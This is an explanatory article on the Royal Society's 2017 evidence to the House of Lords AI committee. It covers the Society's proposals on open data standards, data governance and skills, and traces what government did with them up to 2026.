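# The Royal Society's 2017 evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

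## What did the Royal Society send to the Lords committee, and what was it based on?

In September 2017 the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, sent written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament. The committee was studying the economic, ethical and social implications of artificial intelligence (AI). Parliament published the submission as AIC0168. The Society had spent almost two years on a project about machine learning, the form of AI in which a system learns a task from examples and data instead of following rules written in advance. Its evidence on data governance, skills and public trust grew out of that work.

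### The inquiry

A select committee is a group of members whom one House of Parliament appoints to investigate a subject, take evidence and report. The Lords appointed this one on 29 June 2017, with 13 members from several parties and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, as chair. Its job was to make recommendations to government, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). Such a committee cannot make law or give ministers orders, but ministers reply to its report in writing, and the House then debates the report.

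On 19 July 2017 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence invited anyone with relevant knowledge to submit evidence. Its *Call for evidence* (2017) contained eleven questions, ranging from the current state of the technology to what Britain could learn from other countries. Several were close to the Society's own work: how to prepare the public for wider use of AI, including through education and retraining; whether to improve public understanding of it; how to manage data for the public good; and whether to regulate AI at all. The committee also wanted practical examples and asked respondents to say how they had defined AI.

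Respondents had seven weeks, until 6 September, to submit up to six sides of A4. The first page of the call ruled out anything longer, but the instructions at the back allowed a longer paper if it came with a one-page summary. By October the committee had received 207 pieces of evidence. The UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* lists the Royal Society among the bodies whose submissions the committee had accepted, alongside Microsoft, IBM, the Information Commissioner's Office and the governments of Canada and Japan. The final count was 223 pieces of evidence, and the committee also heard 57 witnesses in person over 22 sessions between October and December 2017.

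Under the terms of the call, a submission became the committee's property, and the committee decided whether to accept it as evidence and whether to publish it. Neither decision implied that the committee agreed with the submission. Members could then quote it, cite it, invite its authors to speak, or not use it at all. The government could still reject an idea from a submission if it reached the committee's final recommendations.

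The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), quotes the Society's submission, AIC0168, on how members of the public judge machine learning. It also cites the submission, along with five others, for the point that government and public institutions have access to a wide range of datasets. This account of the submission relies on those passages and on the Society's own reports. The submission may not include every proposal in those reports, because the Society had about six pages and its machine learning report alone runs to 128.

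### The machine learning report

The Society launched its policy project on machine learning in November 2015 to work out what the technology could do over the next five to ten years and what obstacles it faced. It published the resulting report, *Machine learning*, on 25 April 2017, less than five months before the committee's deadline.

Peter Donnelly, a statistician who directed the Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics at Oxford, chaired the working group. Most of its thirteen other members came from universities, and some worked outside computer science, including Margaret Boden in cognitive science at Sussex and Roger Brownsword in law at King's College London. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser came from business. Three members took jobs at companies during the project. Yee-Whye Teh joined DeepMind in August 2016, Neil Lawrence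 went to Amazon a month later, and Zoubin Ghahramani became chief scientist at Uber in March 2017.

By the time of publication, five of the fourteen people responsible for the report held positions in companies. Four of the five were at large technology firms with an obvious interest in the subject: Hassabis and three others who had moved there recently. Members took part as individuals and declared their interests, but the membership list includes nobody from a trade union, a consumer body or a civil liberties group. The Society sought wider opinion through a survey and a public dialogue (long discussions with members of the public) that it ran with the polling company Ipsos MORI.

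Four outside referees checked the technical content and presentation before the Society's Council approved the text. The Society did not ask them to endorse the recommendations. One referee was Mike Lynch, the founder of Invoke Capital, who later sent his own evidence to the Lords committee.

#### What the group meant by machine learning

In traditional programming, a person writes out the steps a computer should follow to solve a problem. In machine learning, the person sets a task and supplies many examples, and the system learns from them how to get from the input to the desired output.

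A spam filter is the simplest of the group's illustrations. The system starts with emails already labelled as spam or not spam, and learns which words, sender names and other features are associated with each label. It uses these associations to sort new emails into folders, and when a user moves a misfiled message, the correction becomes another example. This method doesn't require a complete definition of spam, which nobody has.

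Many spam filters keep learning after their release, which the working group called online learning. It pointed out that such a system improves with use, but nobody can check the effects of an update before it reaches users. In 2017 it was more common to train a system, test it and then freeze it, because this let people check it first.

The group attributed recent progress to more data, more computing power and better algorithms. It cited one image-labelling contest in which accuracy rose from 72% in 2010 to 96% in 2015, surpassing the human score, but people were still much better at recognising things in general. The group also warned that the systems of the time lacked common sense, so their failures could be severe, and that they were poor at applying what they had learned in one domain to another.

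#### "Careful stewardship"

The central argument is that Britain's strong research and run of successful start-ups would not be enough to benefit the country as a whole. That would also depend on conditions that government, universities and business could still influence. The Royal Society called shaping these conditions "careful stewardship". *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), the press release as carried by Donnelly's institute, the Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics, gave a horizon of five to ten years for this work.

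The working group wanted action in three main areas. The first was data, which it wanted to make easier to use through open data standards, shared formats that let one organisation find and reuse what another has released. The second was people and research, from school lessons to more doctoral places. The third was governance of the social and ethical questions that new uses of data raise.

The evidence also discusses business throughout. The group found the uptake of machine learning across British industry "patchy" and named manufacturing, law, energy and transport among the fields that could use it. It asked government to ensure that its advice services for small firms had enough expertise in data to help them.

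In the report, the group asked funders to support research on seven topics, including interpretability (being able to tell why a system produced a given result), robustness, privacy and fairness. It reasoned that people's willingness to accept machine learning would depend partly on whether researchers solved these problems. For example, a patient may reasonably distrust a diagnosis that no doctor can explain, and better methods might reduce that distrust.

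The Royal Society wanted the benefits of the technology shared because that was fair, and also because a public that saw none of them might turn against it. It wrote that early action would help to avoid "a potentially substantial backlash". Someone who cares mostly about the backlash could be content once people feel reassured, even if the benefits are still shared unfairly.

The report has little detail on how the benefits should be shared. Most of its recommendations are addressed to government, schools, universities or research funders. The one on the future of work is only that "society" give urgent consideration to how the benefits can be shared, and it names no responsible institution and proposes no measure. The wide differences between existing forecasts of the effect on jobs partly excuse this, but careful stewardship was supposed to ensure that the benefits were shared.

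### Why the Society wrote about machine learning and the committee about AI

The Society had explained its focus on machine learning the year before. Writing for the Royal Society (2016) to a House of Commons inquiry on robotics and AI, Donnelly described AI as a broad term that covers many technologies. He said the media focused mostly on human-level AI, which he thought was still some way off, while machine learning was already affecting people's lives through voice recognition on phones and Facebook's friend suggestions. The opportunities and risks depended on the application, he added, so policymakers would have to consider what a system was for.

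The Lords committee partly accepted this case. It noted in its report that many computer scientists preferred "machine learning" because the term was more precise and less likely to mislead the public. It still chose "AI", partly because the public knew the term, "for all its difficult baggage", but mostly because the field was wider than machine learning, its most successful branch, which had not always been dominant and might not remain so. In the 1980s the excitement had been about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by following rules written in advance. The committee also thought that the exact mechanism did not matter for many of the issues before it. That seems right, since someone refused a loan by a computer has much the same grievance whether the program learned its criteria or a programmer wrote them.

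In practice the two vocabularies overlapped a good deal. The committee used the government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise need human intelligence, and added that such systems can usually learn or adapt. Unless it stated otherwise, it meant narrow systems, which are built for specific tasks. Most systems that fit that description in 2017 used machine learning.

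The difference between machine learning and AI matters when the committee paraphrases the Society's report. The Society's working group had written that it was not appropriate to set up governance structures "for machine learning per se". The committee summarised this as an argument for sectoral approaches to regulating AI. The general position is the same, but the committee's version is broader because it also covers expert systems and other AI that does not learn.

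### Where the submission falls in the sequence

In a letter to the Commons dated 27 April 2016, a year before the machine learning report, Donnelly offered to share early findings and host a discussion. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee then took oral evidence from Nick Jennings, a member of his working group. In its October 2016 report, the committee recommended a standing commission on AI but judged it too soon for specific regulation. In a statement for the Royal Society (2017), Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson responded to the government's reply and welcomed its promise to draw on expert advice about principles and regulation.

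Leyser and Richardson were speaking as co-chairs of a separate project on data governance, which the Society ran with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Richardson was also one of the four referees of the machine learning report. In that report the Society had said that Britain needed a new framework for governing data and had left its design to the joint project. The two academies published their answer, the joint data report, on 28 June 2017, one day before the Lords appointed the committee. Slides from a November 2017 talk at the Foundation for Science and Technology (2017) keep the two reports apart: the sector-by-sector approach to machine learning belongs to the April report, while the proposal for a stewardship body, a new national institution to oversee data governance, belongs to the June one. (That body is a different thing from the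 "careful stewardship" of April, despite the shared word.)

The submission followed in September. The Hall-Pesenti review came out on 15 October 2017, with 18 recommendations for growing the AI industry. The government had commissioned it from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentAI. Three days later, the Royal Society said in its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) that it had contributed to the review and was pleased that the review included several of the Society's own recommendations.

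The effect of the Society's six-page submission, AIC0168, is hard to isolate, and it may have had little to do with the points on which the committee agrees with the Society. The committee named the machine learning report, the joint data report and the Hall-Pesenti review among the works it had tried to build upon, so its members could have come across the Society's ideas in those. Members also visited DeepMind, Hassabis's company, a week after the deadline for evidence.

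The committee published its own report on 16 April 2018. Its main proposal was to put ethics at the centre of AI's development, with five principles as the basis of a code for all sectors, according to the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). The government responded formally on 28 June in *AI in the UK* (2018), and the Lords debated the report on 19 November, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament. In December 2020 another Lords committee, the Liaison Committee, published a follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*. The Lords did not debate that report until 25 May 2022, when Lord Clement-Jones opened by remarking on the pace of AI's development throughout both inquiries (Hansard, 2022).

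## What did it want done about data?

The Royal Society wanted government to release more of its data and make it easier for machines to read. It reasoned that anyone building a machine learning system for a new task needs examples of that task, and that public bodies hold a great many, from hospital records to economic statistics. Where the data was too sensitive to publish, the Society wanted safe ways to share it.

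The machine learning report cited estimates that public sector data was worth £1.8 billion a year directly to the British economy, and up to £6.8 billion with wider benefits included. It said the government had made a good start, with more than 40,000 datasets already open through data.gov.uk and Britain ranking well in international comparisons. The report called for a "new wave" of open data, this time with machine learning in mind.

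### Why publishing data is not enough

Data is open when its licence lets anyone reuse, share and modify it. Open data can still be of little use if fields are mislabelled or entries are incomplete, and a system trained on such data may learn the mistakes.

Suppose every council in England publishes a spreadsheet of potholes, and a researcher wants to train a system to predict which roads will need repair. One council gives locations as postcodes, another as street names and a third as map coordinates. "Urgent" means within a day in one file and within a month in another. Some councils leave the depth column blank, which could mean the hole was shallow or that nobody measured it. All of this data is public, but the researcher can't combine the files without weeks of guesswork, and every wrong guess will put an error in the training data. If the councils had agreed on one way to record location,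 one definition of "urgent" and one code for a missing measurement, a program could combine the files.

The group used the term "open data standards" for agreements of this kind. It was especially concerned with metadata, the information attached to a dataset about where it is, how it is structured, what it means and what users may do with it. Thousands of technical standards for data and metadata already existed, but each covered a tiny part of the problem, and organisations used different ones. The group recommended new open standards designed for analysis by machines, and said government had "a key role" in creating them.

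This recommendation is rather thin. If the problem is too many standards, a new one helps only if organisations adopt it, and the group proposed nothing that would make them do so. It also didn't say who should write the standards or by when.

The Royal Society wanted data from research funded by charities or the public to be open by default. It said funders should cover the cost of preparing the data, including staff, and journals should require its release where appropriate. It also argued that sharing data could benefit scientists themselves, citing a study of cancer research in which papers that published their data had 69% more citations. This doesn't prove that sharing the data caused the difference.

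Some systems need less outside data than this argument suggests. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, trained first on 30 million moves from games between human amateurs, then on millions of games it played against itself. The group thought such synthetic data was useful but warned against relying on it too heavily, because a simulation may leave out something that matters in the real world. That risk is greater when simulating a hospital than when simulating Go, which has fixed rules that a computer can reproduce exactly.

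### Sharing data that is too sensitive to publish

Some of the most valuable public records, above all those of the National Health Service (NHS), are about identifiable people. The group proposed access agreements for these records, under which a public body lets specific users work with the data on legally binding terms that set out acceptable uses. Its model was UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers' health and genetic information. Researchers can often share summaries when participants' consent doesn't allow them to share individual records. For example, a genetic study can publish how often each variant occurs in people with and without a disease, and other scientists can do most of the analyses they want with those figures.

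UK Biobank is an easier case than the NHS because its participants volunteered for research, whereas patients give their details to a hospital to get treatment. The group acknowledged the "natural and legitimate concerns" about NHS data and left the question of how to balance privacy and public good to the joint project with the British Academy.

The group also advised researchers to ask participants for the broadest ethically acceptable consent. Broad consent lets researchers use the data in studies that nobody has thought of yet, so participants can't know exactly what they are agreeing to.

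Removing names and addresses offers some protection, but the Lords committee heard conflicting evidence about how much. Olivier Thereaux, head of technology at the Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes open data, said that AI could re-identify people very efficiently, even after fairly good attempts to disguise them. One way is to compare a dataset with others that contain the missing details. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforced data protection law, replied that anonymisation had only to be sufficient, not perfect. She added that a bill then before Parliament would make it a crime to re-identify people, except for certain legitimate purposes. The committee agreed with Denham that the methods were good enough for most purposes.

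Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben (2017) wrote *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* for Privacy International. Kaltheuner later appeared in person and was among the witnesses who persuaded the committee to ask who controls data rather than who owns it. Thereaux used a phone call to explain the difficulty with ownership. The record of the call concerns the caller, the friend who answers and the phone companies, so it can't easily belong to just one of them. Control also suits the Society's access agreements better, since patients may want a say over their records whether or not they own them.

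### A body to oversee data governance

In their joint data report, the two academies considered who should settle disputes about new uses of data. They worried more about future uses than familiar ones. According to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), the existing framework could not keep pace with technological advances.

The British Academy and Royal Society wrote that the meaning of core concepts in data governance was shifting, and that data use was affecting individuals and communities "in new and unexpected ways". Consent, for example, is fairly straightforward when a hospital explains a study to a patient, asks them to join and records the answer. But a company might combine someone's shopping and location data and infer an illness that the person has told nobody about. The person may have agreed to the collection of each piece of data without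 considering what the pieces would reveal together.

The academies wanted a set of high-level principles and a new institution. The overarching principle was that data governance should promote human flourishing, which includes wellbeing and the need for individuals and communities to thrive. The British Academy's *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world* describes this principle as deliberately broad. In a dispute, the principle should remind people that data exists to serve human communities, not the other way round.

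The principle of human flourishing is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle disputes over data. A hospital that wants to share records to train a diagnostic tool can appeal to it, and so can a patient who wants to keep those records private. A lot therefore depends on the institution that applies the principle.

The academies wanted the stewardship body to have three functions, which the law firm Bristows' *Data Management and Use* (2017) summarises. It would anticipate, monitor and evaluate, which meant considering possible futures and managing risks. It would build practices and set standards, so that good methods could spread quickly between sectors. It would also clarify, enforce and remedy, with proper arrangements for gathering evidence, debating and deciding. According to UKAuthority's *Royal Society and British Academy call for new independent body*, it would be independent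 and would steward the whole system without replacing existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office.

Their precedent came from fertility medicine. After the birth of the first test-tube baby, the Warnock inquiry examined the social and ethical issues and recommended what became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The British Academy's *Data governance* praises the authority for its independent and trusted advice, but concedes that data may be more complicated because its use affects everyone every day. The authority also licenses clinics, which can't offer treatments such as IVF without a licence.

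The Society's proposal for a national stewardship body comes from the joint data report, and it is unclear whether the Society repeated the proposal in AIC0168. The Lords committee mentions the recommendation without citing the submission. It cites the joint report separately, on the problem of valuing data. The Royal Statistical Society (2017) made a similar proposal, for a Convention on Data Ethics, to the same inquiry.

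### Who would gain from open public data?

The committee cited AIC0168 on the range of datasets in public hands, then listed some difficulties. Many NHS records were still on paper, and the mapping agency Ordnance Survey had plenty of labelled data but not enough computing power to use it fully. Many universities, charities and small companies complained that they couldn't easily get large, good-quality datasets. Making their own was expensive. ImageNet, a database of around 14 million images, employed 48,940 people in 167 countries at its peak.

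The committee hoped that public data would help these smaller organisations compete with the big, mostly American technology companies. But Mike Lynch, who had refereed the machine learning report, told the committee that the open data movement was a "rather academic debate" that ignored the economic and strategic value of public bodies' data. He feared that an AI company could take NHS data for free, build a product with it and then hold the NHS "to ransom" when selling it back. Lynch wanted government to work out which of its data was strategic and to bargain over it, for example by demanding prices as good as any other customer's.

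This objection has some force because Google and DeepMind were among the witnesses who asked the government to release more public datasets and develop open data standards, much as the Society had. Both companies could combine free public data with private data and computing power that no small rival had.

The Society's working group had already noted that organisations with early access to data could gain a lasting advantage, and its recommendation on open data included "recognising the value of strategic datasets". But it didn't say which datasets were strategic or what a public body should ask for in return, the questions Lynch had raised.

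The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers, opposed any interference with companies' freedom of contract over the data they held. It argued that data "is not a finite resource" and that one organisation's commercial use of a dataset did not stop another from using the same data for social purposes. It also said that raw data had no intrinsic value and that businesses that had invested in building and protecting datasets were entitled to a return.

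These arguments are hard to reconcile. If other people can use a dataset without diminishing it, that is a reason to share it, and if raw data has no value, it is hard to see why a company would mind. The CBI's point about investment is better, since fewer firms would pay to build a dataset if they had to give it away. But the Society had not proposed requiring companies to share data. Its working group thought it made little sense for them to share data that was sensitive or gave them a significant competitive advantage, and it encouraged only voluntary sharing where both sides would benefit.

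The committee partly accepted several of these arguments. It recommended that public bodies make their data available to AI researchers and developers wherever possible and appropriate, "with regard to its potential commercial value". Many of these bodies would first have to digitise their records in "unified and compatible formats", which is close to the Society's request for standards. The committee's model was Transport for London, which releases its data through a single point of access, with terms of use and privacy controls.

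In response to concerns like Lynch's, the committee wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to help public bodies estimate what their data was worth, and to have the power to review the terms of significant deals before those bodies signed them. It also accepted that open data was often "too blunt an instrument" for sensitive or valuable information. For personal data, it was interested in Open Banking, which started in January 2018 and requires banks to share a customer's financial data with another firm if the customer gives permission. The committee wanted similar arrangements in other fields.

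The committee also discussed data trusts, which the Hall-Pesenti review had proposed as a way for organisations to share data on agreed terms. The review described a trust as "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework", not a legal entity. Some witnesses instead meant a kind of co-operative that people could choose to join and help to run. The committee seems to have mixed up the two at one point, because it attributes the co-operative version to the review and then complains that the review's proposal would give individuals no voice. But it clearly recommends that trusts should represent the people whose data they hold, perhaps through regular consultation or personal data representatives.

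### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The committee wanted much of this work done by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had announced but not yet set up. The Centre would guide the development of data trusts, study Open Banking and produce guidance on approaches like Transport for London's.

The committee traced the Centre partly to the Society's proposal for a stewardship body and partly to the Conservative Party's manifesto. Taylor (2020), the Centre's chair, wrote in *Using data for the public good* that the academies' report had "helped set the wheels in motion" within government. The dates suggest a smaller role, since the manifesto promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission in May 2017, a month before the joint data report came out. But the academies had been consulting on the subject for about a year by then, so their ideas may have reached ministers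 before the report was published.

The academies welcomed the plans for the Centre, which they said mirrored many of their aspirations. The government set it up in 2018 to anticipate risks and gaps in regulation, develop good practice and advise government. The first two functions match what the academies had proposed, but in place of the third they had wanted a body to "clarify, enforce and remedy". The Centre could recommend that a regulator act, but it couldn't issue orders.

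It was also less independent than the academies had wanted, because it was part of a government department. Ministers said they intended to give it a basis in law, but they never did, so they could change it without asking Parliament. In February 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Encouraging organisations to adopt technology responsibly is a much narrower job than overseeing how the country governs data.

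The academies' question is still open, and in 2026 the UK government called for evidence on whether the rules for data suit current technology. Its *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* lists data protection law, parts of the Digital Economy Act and separate requirements for fields such as health. This mix of rules is much like the one the academies wanted a single body to oversee.

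### The National Data Library

The request for usable public data has had more success. Its main successor is the National Data Library, a government project to give researchers, companies and public services secure access to public sector datasets and let them link those datasets. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* describes it as potentially "a vital piece of enabling infrastructure" for public services and economic growth.

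In February 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the government had delivered six of the seven recommendations on data in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She counted the publication of guidance on preparing datasets for AI, and of details about "kickstarter" projects that would make important datasets available to AI researchers. These are early steps, because publishing the details of a project falls far short of providing a working library.

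The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* takes up the Society's 2017 request in more detail. It covers file formats, the quality of data and metadata, working practices, and legal and ethical compliance. It uses a framework from the Open Data Institute, which had criticised the Action Plan for including little about formal standards for the quality and origin of data. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister explained that departments should now document where a dataset came from, what reuse they permit and the legal basis for it. That would answer many of the questions facing the researcher with the pothole spreadsheets. But because this is guidance, a department that ignores it may face no penalty, which was also the weakness of the original recommendation.

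Common formats also can't solve delays in getting permission. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told a Lords committee that researchers sometimes waited months or years for British health data, and that some gave up or never applied. The witness blamed complex, inefficient systems for managing access, only some of them technological. The government has created a Health Data Research Service to give researchers a single place to apply.

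Lynch's objection has also come up again. During debates on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Baroness Kidron proposed that government treat valuable public data, such as the NHS's, as "sovereign data assets". Lord Tarassenko, who had spent 15 years developing algorithms to analyse NHS data, supported the amendment and thought it would let industry as well as individual researchers use the data (Parallel Parliament, *All 3 Lord Tarassenko contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act*). Kidron later told the Lords that the minister had hoped the National Data Library would deal with privacy and value for the public purse. She had since heard from a technology entrepreneur that companies were lobbying hard for NHS patient data through the library, on the promise of less bureaucracy (Parallel Parliament, *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

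## What did it ask for on skills?

In 2017 the Royal Society thought Britain had too few people who knew how to use data. Almost a quarter of the population lacked basic digital skills. Fewer than one in five students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took any mathematics after 16. The drug company GSK reported that a quarter of its data science vacancies had gone unfilled for 18 months.

In its machine learning report, the Royal Society said that everyone needed a basic understanding of machine learning, many professionals needed to know enough to use it well, and the country needed more specialists. The Society also wanted immigration rules that would let British employers and universities recruit from abroad.

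### From primary school to the PhD

The working group wanted schools to teach the key concepts by 2022, with support for teachers. It suggested topics for pupils aged 7 to 18, starting with what a computer program is and how algorithms sort data, and ending with the ethics of automated decisions and the consequences of different errors. For example, a cancer test that misses a tumour does a different kind of harm from one that alarms a healthy patient. Most of these topics need little or no programming.

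The group called people at the middle level "informed users", meaning people in fields such as law or medicine who know the strengths and weaknesses of existing algorithms and can choose between them. It compared them to a company's in-house lawyers, who deal with many questions themselves and know when to call in a specialist. It thought the quickest way to train more of them was for government to fund a programme of master's degrees, perhaps alongside online courses. It didn't say how many places the programme should offer or how much funding it should get.

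To train more specialists, the group wanted the government to prioritise machine learning when it allocated the 1,000 extra PhD places announced in the March 2017 budget. It also wanted training capacity to keep growing as long as there were enough good candidates.

The group also worried about losing the people who would teach these students. Companies were offering researchers "very attractive packages", and three of the group's own members had taken company jobs during the project. If a few large firms employed most of the talent, the result could be a "research monoculture" that neglected questions of little commercial interest. The group asked universities and funders to treat keeping leading researchers as urgent, but didn't suggest how to keep them.

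The Royal Society's recommendation on immigration was even vaguer. Ten months after the Brexit referendum, it asked that research and innovation continue to have access to the skills they needed, but it did not specify any visa or number.

### Steps worth taking whatever happens to jobs

Forecasts of the effect on jobs varied widely. In one, automation could replace up to 15 million British jobs over the coming decades, while in another, machines could do more than 70% of the tasks in only 10% of jobs. The group therefore favoured "no regrets" steps, which would help in a range of possible futures and leave room to change policy later.

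Its main example was teaching more people to understand data and statistics. Suppose an insurance company buys a system that assesses claims. If the system replaces most of the clerks, those who understand data have a better chance of finding other work. If the clerks keep their jobs and use the system, understanding data helps them notice its mistakes. If the company abandons the system, they can still use what they learned.

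The argument works well for basic literacy and informed users, the two levels the group applied it to. It is much weaker for PhD places, because a doctorate takes years and prepares someone for a narrow field that may not need them.

Teaching even basic literacy takes time from other subjects. Andrew Orlowski, executive editor of the technology news site The Register, told the Lords committee that his children learned algorithms every week but history only once or twice a term. The committee agreed that computing should not expand at the expense of the arts and humanities, which it expected to become more important as AI spread.

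### How the Hall-Pesenti review and the committee compare

The Society's submission, AIC0168, argued that "additional resources to increase this talent pool are critically needed", especially for training PhD students. The committee quoted this in its report's chapter on developing AI. The same words are in the machine learning report, so the Society evidently reused some text from that report. The committee also quoted the submission on university spin-outs, companies that academics set up to sell their research. A machine learning spin-out may have no patent to license, because its main asset is what the founders know.

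In its discussion of education, the committee relies on two Royal Society reports about school computing, from 2012 and November 2017. It doesn't cite AIC0168, so there is no sign that the submission influenced what the committee said about schools.

The Hall-Pesenti review had addressed some of the same issues six months earlier and made more specific proposals on skills, according to the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017).

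| | Royal Society, April 2017 | UK government (Hall-Pesenti review), October 2017 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Key concepts taught within five years; support for teachers | No recommendation | Ethics restored to the computing curriculum; time and retraining for teachers |
| Master's level | New programme funded by government | 300 students sponsored by industry; one-year conversion degrees if there is demand | Conversion courses of three to six months |
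| PhDs | Priority in sharing out 1,000 places | At least 200 extra places, growing every year | More places, with industry paying half |
| Recruitment from abroad | Access to needed skills | International fellowships; openness to eligible experts | Machine learning on the list of shortage occupations |

When the Royal Society welcomed the review, it listed funded master's courses, more PhD training and building digital skills "at every level from schools to universities" among their points of agreement. But none of the review's 18 recommendations was about schools, and it recommended that industry, not government, pay for the first master's students.

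The figure of 200 PhD places was a compromise. Jérôme Pesenti told the committee that demand would soon be in the thousands. He said he and Wendy Hall had lowered their numbers after talking to civil servants, because there were too few academics to teach more students. He thought Britain should be considering tens of thousands of places within a decade.

### What the government delivered

#### Master's degrees

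The conversion courses grew the most. These are master's degrees in AI or data science for graduates of other subjects. From 2020, the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, paid for new courses and scholarships. Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated the first phase, which cost £13.5 million and enrolled over 7,600 students against a target of 2,500.

Most of the growth came from overseas students. The share of students from the UK fell from 56% of the 2020/21 intake to 14% two years later, and there weren't enough applicants from the priority groups in Britain to fill the scholarships. Overseas students who stayed still added to the British workforce, and many were finding jobs in the UK, but a programme for training British workers now depended partly on immigration policy.

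The second phase reserved its scholarships for UK students and gave priority to women, Black students, disabled students and people from poorer backgrounds. The Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026) reports 2,530 scholarships and at least 16,314 total enrolments. In 2023–24, 41% of students on these courses were women, compared with 33% on similar courses outside the programme. Among UK students, 25% were Black, compared with 14% on the similar courses. Some of these students might have taken another AI course without a scholarship, so the programme may have increased diversity in the field as a whole by less than these figures suggest.

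The evidence on jobs is more limited. In the first phase, 265 graduates answered a survey two months after finishing, and 45% of them had a new job and 8% had started a doctorate. In the second phase, over half of the British respondents had found a job, received an offer or started a doctorate, but a third were still looking. People who are doing well may be more likely to answer such a survey.

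#### Doctorates

In April 2018 the government and industry agreed an AI Sector Deal that promised 1,000 AI PhDs by 2025, according to ITPro's *Government and tech sector invest £1 billion in the UK's AI future*. This equals the review's minimum of 200 a year for five years.

The UK government later announced 65 Centres for Doctoral Training, which teach PhD students in groups and have over 4,000 places in total. Businesses, charities and universities are sharing the cost of more than £1 billion, much as the committee wanted. But the centres cover engineering and the physical sciences, so only some of the places are in AI.

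#### Visas

In November 2017 the government doubled the number of "exceptional talent" visas to 2,000 a year. The Royal Society is one of the bodies that endorse applicants. The committee welcomed the change but thought the visa was too demanding for the people who put research into practice, so it wanted machine learning on the shortage list. Employers could offer jobs on that list to people from outside Europe without advertising them in Europe first.

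In 2020 the government replaced the exceptional talent visa with the Global Talent visa, which has no annual limit. Free movement ended a year later, so European recruits needed visas too. Moving to the UK therefore became easier for top researchers but harder for ordinary developers from Europe.

#### Schools

In its autumn 2017 budget, the government promised £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers, about three times the existing number, and a national centre to support them. Between 2012 and 2017, the government had met only 68% of its target for recruiting trainee computing teachers in England.

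The 2014 computing curriculum was still in force when the Society's five-year deadline passed in 2022. In November 2025 the government said it would replace the GCSE in computer science, an exam pupils usually take at 16, with a broader one in computing. It plans to introduce the new curriculum in 2028, eleven years after the Society's request.

### Too few specialists, or too few employers using AI?

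Most of the evidence that Britain lacked specialists comes from employers' survey answers and job advertisements. Mellors-Bourne cites a 2020 survey in which 62% of organisations using or developing AI said they couldn't meet their goals because staff or applicants lacked the skills. Advertisements for data scientists and advanced analysts rose by 231% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 36% for all jobs. The government estimated in 2021 that universities would produce no more than 10,000 data scientists a year, when there were potentially 178,000 specialist roles to fill.

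That last comparison exaggerates the gap because it ignores people who learn the work on the job or move from related fields. The survey covered only organisations that were already working with AI, so it provides no information about the many that were not.

By mid-2025 only one in six British businesses used AI, and the share was lower among small and medium-sized firms, according to the UK government. Employers have also been reluctant to pay for training. The Office for Students found that they mostly helped the conversion courses with mentoring and placements, and that the number of scholarships they pledged, already small, had declined. If companies had been desperate for these graduates, more would probably have paid to train them.

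Both problems seem to have been real, but for different employers. AI companies struggled to hire researchers, and some funded PhD students themselves. Most other firms had little use for a researcher and needed someone who could tell them whether AI would help. "Informed users" suited that need well, and the Society was right to treat them separately from specialists.

It is less clear whether training more people helped universities keep their staff. The evaluations of the conversion courses count people who started a doctorate, not those who stayed to teach. Extra PhD places also don't change the difference in pay between universities and companies, and companies can hire the new researchers as easily as the old ones. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had suggested to the committee that universities let some departments pay above their usual salaries, which at least addresses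 the reason staff leave.

### Skills policy in 2025 and 2026

Government policy has since moved towards the wider workforce. In June 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a partnership with 11 companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI, Computer Weekly reported. The government later raised the target to 10 million by 2030. Government research found that only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work. The target counts how many people are trained, which doesn't show whether they can do anything new afterwards.

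TechFirst, which is for young people, had reached over 100,000 of them by the time of the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* update. The UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* sets aside £96.8 million, mostly for scholarships for 1,000 undergraduates a year, and £48.4 million to give 500 PhD students up to £10,000 each. Both schemes are for domestic students. The government is also paying for master's degrees in AI and for fellowships that let established professionals from any field learn to use AI.

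Career changers without much money lost the most when government scholarships for the conversion courses ended in 2024–25. Most universities expect to offer very few scholarships of their own. Undergraduate scholarships are a poor substitute, because over half of the students on these courses were older than 25. People without a degree usually could not take a conversion master's even before the scholarships ended.

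### Does the 2017 list still fit?

AI now writes much of the code at leading laboratories, which few people planning a curriculum in 2017 would have expected. The proposals that depended least on programming remain the most relevant. A pupil who understands why a system produces false positives can apply that understanding to a chatbot as well as a spam filter. A lawyer still has to know when an automated summary of a contract is likely to be wrong.

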